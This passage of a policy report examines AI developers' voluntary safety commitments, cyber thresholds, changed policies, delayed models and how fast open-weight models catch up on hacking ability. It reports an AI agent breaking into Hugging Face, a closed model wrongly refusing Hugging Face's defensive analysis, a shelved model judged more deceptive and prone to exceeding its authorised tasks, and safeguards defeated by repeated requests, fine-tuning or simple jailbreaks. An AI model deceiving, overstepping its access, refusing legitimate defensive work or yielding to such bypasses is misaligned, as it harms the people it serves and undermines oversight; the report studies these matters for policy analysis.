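The most detailed study of compliance concerns the older White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised.

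The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The results section puts this average at 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits the individual scores.)

Red-teaming is the commitment most closely related to cyber thresholds. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every area they had promised to test, including hacking. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

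A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some of the companies with zeros largely don't build models. The scoring could also be generous, since companies that don't generate images or audio got full marks for labelling them.

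The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The seven original signers averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. Measuring the effect of signing would have required scoring the companies before they signed.

Few clear breaches have been recorded, partly because companies have made few clear promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The framework was still a draft, but that is a poor excuse because the Seoul deadline for a final version had passed five months earlier.

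Some companies have also applied their rules when they could have argued that the rules did not apply. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, mainly to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had built more accurate classifiers to meet that standard, and that it had applied safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability without proof that it had reached that level. Both companies followed their published policies, although doing so was a burden.

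### Promises that changed

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to outside testing in the final version of August 2025, under which the company "may" notify law enforcement.

xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, left them out. METR still counts the final version among the nine frameworks with capability thresholds, so such a count can miss a change like this.

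Google DeepMind also made its cyber thresholds vaguer. Version 2.0 of its framework had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and version 3.0 replaced them with one general definition. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk its model adds beyond that from competitors' models. Neither company published a clear justification for its changes. Both may have kept stricter rules internally, but outsiders can't tell whether they made the changes because they had learned something or because they wanted more discretion.

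Anthropic made a larger change and explained it at length. In its first policy, of September 2023, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this requirement when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Its text on cyber capabilities had never required a pause, so the change mainly affected weapons and automated research. However, much of the industry had used the policy as a model.

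Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and stronger models had appeared by the time it ended.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed thresholds. The US federal government had instead given priority to competitiveness and growth.
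- **Requirements no company could meet alone.** Anthropic cited a RAND report that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

All three stemmed from the concern that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

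The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of the commitments conditional in principle, and that Anthropic did not correct people who believed they were binding.

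Critics answer that the promise was useful even if Anthropic might have broken it. They argue that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, whereas Anthropic will attract much less attention if it discloses a high risk in a published report and justifies the release there. A pause, in their view, would have been convincing evidence that the company took the danger seriously, because pausing is costly. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

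Even so, they ended up with a more favourable view than they started with. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. They thought it would have been worse to keep the promise and invoke the exception, because that would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz is harsher about the substance and says the company is basically giving up on hard commitments, but thinks breaking a promise openly is more honest than breaking it silently later.

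The critics seem right that replacing a promise to pause with risk reports made it harder for the public to hold Anthropic to account. Outsiders now have to evaluate a long argument instead of asking one question before each release. But Anthropic's first reason for the change is hard to dismiss, because the company can't pause at a threshold if it can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until it matches them. Both promises apply only to models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, so a model that was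 exceptionally good only at hacking would not trigger either.

### Models held back

The two best-known delays of late 2026 did not result from a cyber threshold. On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI showed restraint by giving up a finished model, but its customers waited only weeks for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November.

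Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

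Dario Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project's model estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project's forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

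The two assessments are compatible. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it by waiting six weeks, which is a significant setback. But Anthropic's research continues during the wait, so the wait doesn't hold up most of the progress that the next model depends on.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving its successors. Lifland expects this to matter more than the pretraining delay if the company keeps it up. In the same model, the wait delays AI that can match the best human AI researchers by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, but they also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the estimates aren't independent. Amodei had written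 in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and both estimates are far shorter than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it".

No published threshold is known to have required either company to do these things. Anthropic delayed training nine months after it removed its promise to pause, and its policy had no cyber threshold when it withheld Mythos Preview in April. A company's written promises have therefore been a poor guide to when it would delay training or withhold a model.

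### Why waiting alone is hard

Many people inside the industry want it to slow down but doubt that one company can slow down alone. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already written that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

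An example shows why agreement in principle may not be enough. Companies A and B have each finished a model that crosses a cyber threshold, but both models' safeguards need several more months of work. The numbers below are invented and show each company's monthly gain after subtracting its share of the harm from any attacks.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
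| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each company gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both release, so both prefer waiting together. But if B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both release, even if they promised to wait, if breaking that promise carries no penalty. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

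Suppose a company that breaks its promise loses 2 a month because customers leave or its shares fall. Releasing alone would then earn it 2, less than the 3 from waiting. If the other company releases, releasing too would lose it 1, while waiting would lose it nothing. Waiting is better in both cases, so both companies wait. In this table any loss greater than 1 is enough, and a fine would work the same way.

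The company suffers that loss only if someone notices the breach. If outsiders discover 40 per cent of breaches, the expected loss falls from 2 to 0.8, and releasing the model is again the better choice for the company. If they discover 60 per cent, the expected loss is 1.2, and waiting is better. Few people can see that a company skipped a test or used a weak one, although everyone can see that it released a model. Auditors and more precise wording could both raise the rate of discovery. A promise to have "sufficient" safeguards is too vague for anyone to show that a company broke it.

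Suppose B promises to wait only as long as A does. If B can respond immediately, A can't gain by releasing first, because it must choose between earning 3 a month while both wait and 1 a month once both release. If B responds more slowly, A earns 4 a month until B follows. Over six months, A earns 18 by waiting throughout. If A releases at the start, it earns 9 if B follows after one month, but 21 if B takes five months, which is more than it would earn by waiting. A could also gain by releasing in the last month, when B has no time to respond, so these promises work better when neither company knows how long the race will last.

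Anthropic's promises to delay are also conditional and have the same weakness. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. It can read a competitor's published framework, but it would need strong evidence about safeguards the competitor may keep secret.

Conditions in these commitments can also lower standards. Anthropic's old exception allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones, OpenAI has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind can now assess its risk relative to its competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards under such rules, it lowers the baseline for the others. If each company assumes the worst about competitors it can't observe, they can all end up in the bottom right of the table without breaking a promise.

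There is little evidence yet of how strongly customers and investors react. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of its plans in November, so investors at least did not punish the company for waiting. But one morning's trading proves little, especially as the same essay proposed laws that would also slow Anthropic's competitors.

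Customers may also reward companies for commitments they don't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that public scoring could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. If buyers choose a developer because of its framework and never learn whether the developer followed it, a company profits most by promising to delay a release and then releasing anyway.

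## Developers and models the agreements do not reach

A cyber threshold binds only the developer that adopts it. Suppose four developers each build a model that can find zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers, and all four withhold their models. A fifth developer later builds a similar model and publishes it for anyone to download. Criminals will use the fifth model, so the other four have only delayed the harm until the fifth caught up.

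The fifth developer can also loosen the others' thresholds. Microsoft, for example, measures uplift against currently available tools, so an ability stops counting as uplift once a downloadable model has it.

### Who is outside

Fourteen of the 20 Seoul signers have not joined the 2026 White House accord. This matters fairly little for Microsoft and Amazon, since both have published cyber thresholds. It mainly means they have not made the accord's promises about auditors and board committees. Mistral AI, which also has not joined, had not published a framework by December 2025, so it had neither published a threshold nor promised to use an auditor.

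Three of the fourteen are Chinese: Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax. None had published a framework by December 2025. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, has since released some of the open-weight models that are best at hacking. It promised at Seoul not to release a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken that promise. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign at Seoul.

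In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, also signed domestic safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work. The security promises are mostly about protecting the companies' own systems. The commitments don't require a company to set a threshold for hacking ability or to hold back a model that crosses one.

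Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, came closer to setting a threshold in July 2025 with its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers cyberattacks and has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The laboratory found that none of the models it tested that summer had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. But those tests came a year or more before the strongest Chinese models of late 2026, and the framework does not bind other developers.

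### Why a download defeats most safeguards

When someone uses a closed model, the request goes through the developer's computers. The developer can check the account, run classifiers on the request and the answer, keep a record, and ban the user. These safeguards are not part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

Trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. The developer also can't withdraw the model. If it discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can fix its own copy but not anyone else's.

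Attackers have often not needed to remove a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

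Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, to complete safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This work doesn't seem to have done much to prevent misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the model also didn't refuse when Epoch AI's researchers had it attack a browser.

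Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers, as Just Security recounts. A vetted-access programme could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack.

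### What the US framework leaves out

The US government's voluntary framework appears to exclude open-weight models, though officials were reportedly reconsidering this. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the August text covers only the most advanced closed-source models that could endanger national security. It also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

A closed Chinese model could fit the reported definition, but its developer would have to offer it voluntarily. American companies cooperate partly to stay in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese companies have little reason to care about that. The administration has considered other measures, such as a trade blacklist or requiring American companies that host Chinese models to accept liability for breaches. These measures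 would mostly affect law-abiding users. A company in Hugging Face's position might lose access to GLM-5.2, while a ransomware gang could keep its copy.

The exclusion also covers American open models. Tech Policy Press objects that Meta would not have to put Muse Spark 1.2 through the review because it plans to publish the weights, although the closed Muse Spark 1.1 had to go through it. The objection seems right, because review matters more when the company cannot reverse a release. Meta has signed the White House accord, which commits it to monitor its models during deployment, but it cannot monitor copies on other people's computers.

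The government can still test an open model after release without the developer's help. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and it has since tested GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. These results can serve as a warning to defenders, but they come too late to affect the release.

The EU's AI Act reaches further, applying to foreign developers that offer models in Europe. Its exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. However, a fine would not retrieve model weights that had already been released.

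### Moonshot's attempt to remove the knowledge

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning to hack. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026, publishing the weights in early November. During training, the company noticed that the model's hacking ability was rising. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

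Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had three attempts at exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of Linux, with the software's protections switched on. The model had to get its own code to run, and it received the source code and a short hint. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

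| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker might make up the difference with more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would need five attempts to do better than the version without the removal did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the released model may fail some of them however often the attacker tries.

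The most likely reason for the small effect is that exploiting a program takes much the same understanding as debugging it, and Moonshot wanted a model that was good at debugging. The experiment also doesn't show what removal could achieve if a developer started earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. More thorough removal might work better, but would probably also make the model worse at finding flaws for defenders.

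Removal does have an advantage over refusals, because the new owner has to teach the model something instead of just getting it to comply. Teaching a model with nearly three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) takes suitable data and a lot of computing power. A state or a well-funded company could manage it.

Moonshot said it aimed only to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and that its model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This threshold is relative, so if closed models become twice as dangerous, Moonshot can publish a model that is twice as dangerous too, a few months later. Still, Moonshot reported the drawbacks of its safeguard and how little it achieved, which few developers do. Z.ai had signed at Seoul and Moonshot had not, so signing did not reliably indicate which company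 would take more care.

### How long a restriction can protect

Since open models keep improving, restricting a closed one protects people only until an open model catches up. The largest of several estimates of that interval comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI that uses an index of cyber tests.

| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
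|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. When it reported a narrower gap in July, it warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but they soon did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, used ranges with stronger defences than before. Anthropic had given the unrestricted Mythos 5 only to selected partners in June, and by November anyone could download a model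 that did about as well on those ranges.

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model on 1 January 2027 and lets only trusted partners use its hacking abilities. On Epoch AI's estimate, people will be able to download a comparable model between 1 July and 1 August. Lifting the limits in April would give up three or four months of protection, while limits kept until December would protect very little in their last four or five months.

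Defenders can't use the whole interval to find flaws, because patches take time. In the earlier example, the patch for the login flaw was installed on customers' computers 18 weeks after the flaw was discovered. With a lag of six to seven months, or 26 to 30 weeks, defenders would have to find such a flaw in the first eight to 12 weeks for the patch to arrive in time. With AISI's shortest estimate of four months, the patch would be about a week late even if defenders found the flaw on the first day.

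The real interval could be shorter if another closed developer releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. Restricting access to a closed model could lengthen it. Open developers may learn partly by training on the answers of closed models, a practice called distillation that US officials have accused Chinese companies of using, and a model that few people can query would be harder to copy this way. Nobody seems to have measured how much restricting access would lengthen the interval.

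Price matters as well as ability. AISI estimated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. By the time a downloadable model has a given ability, it may also be cheap enough to use on small targets.

### Whether the interval is long enough

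AISI describes the lag between closed models and comparable open ones as preparation time. Fasano and colleagues cite the more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found before comparable open models arrived. On this view, a few months are enough to repair the most important software, and each new closed model gives defenders another few months.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the opposite view. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, had just issued a joint warning about AI-assisted attacks. Uren agreed with what he took to be their reasoning, that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning people. If so, organisations should prepare for attacks instead of arguing about who may use one company's model.

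An experiment with Firefox supports part of Uren's case. Mozilla, the browser's maker, publishes changes to its source code before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 those changes and up to 48 hours to work. The model identified the flaws that the changes fixed and built a web page that stole a file from any visitor who had not yet received the update. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, though building and testing the set-up had cost over $100,000.

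A patch can reveal a flaw to attackers before it protects anyone, which weakens the argument for giving defenders a head start. As defenders fix more flaws with a restricted model, they also publish more hints for attackers using an open model. Firefox now ships updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours.

The attacks in the experiment had limits, however. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Software makers can also keep their fixes private until the update is ready to ship.

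"Moot" therefore seems too strong. A lead of four to seven months is useful to a company like Mozilla, which can write a patch in days and send it to users automatically. It is much less useful to the water company, which has to wait for its vendor's patch and then find a time to install it without interrupting the water supply.
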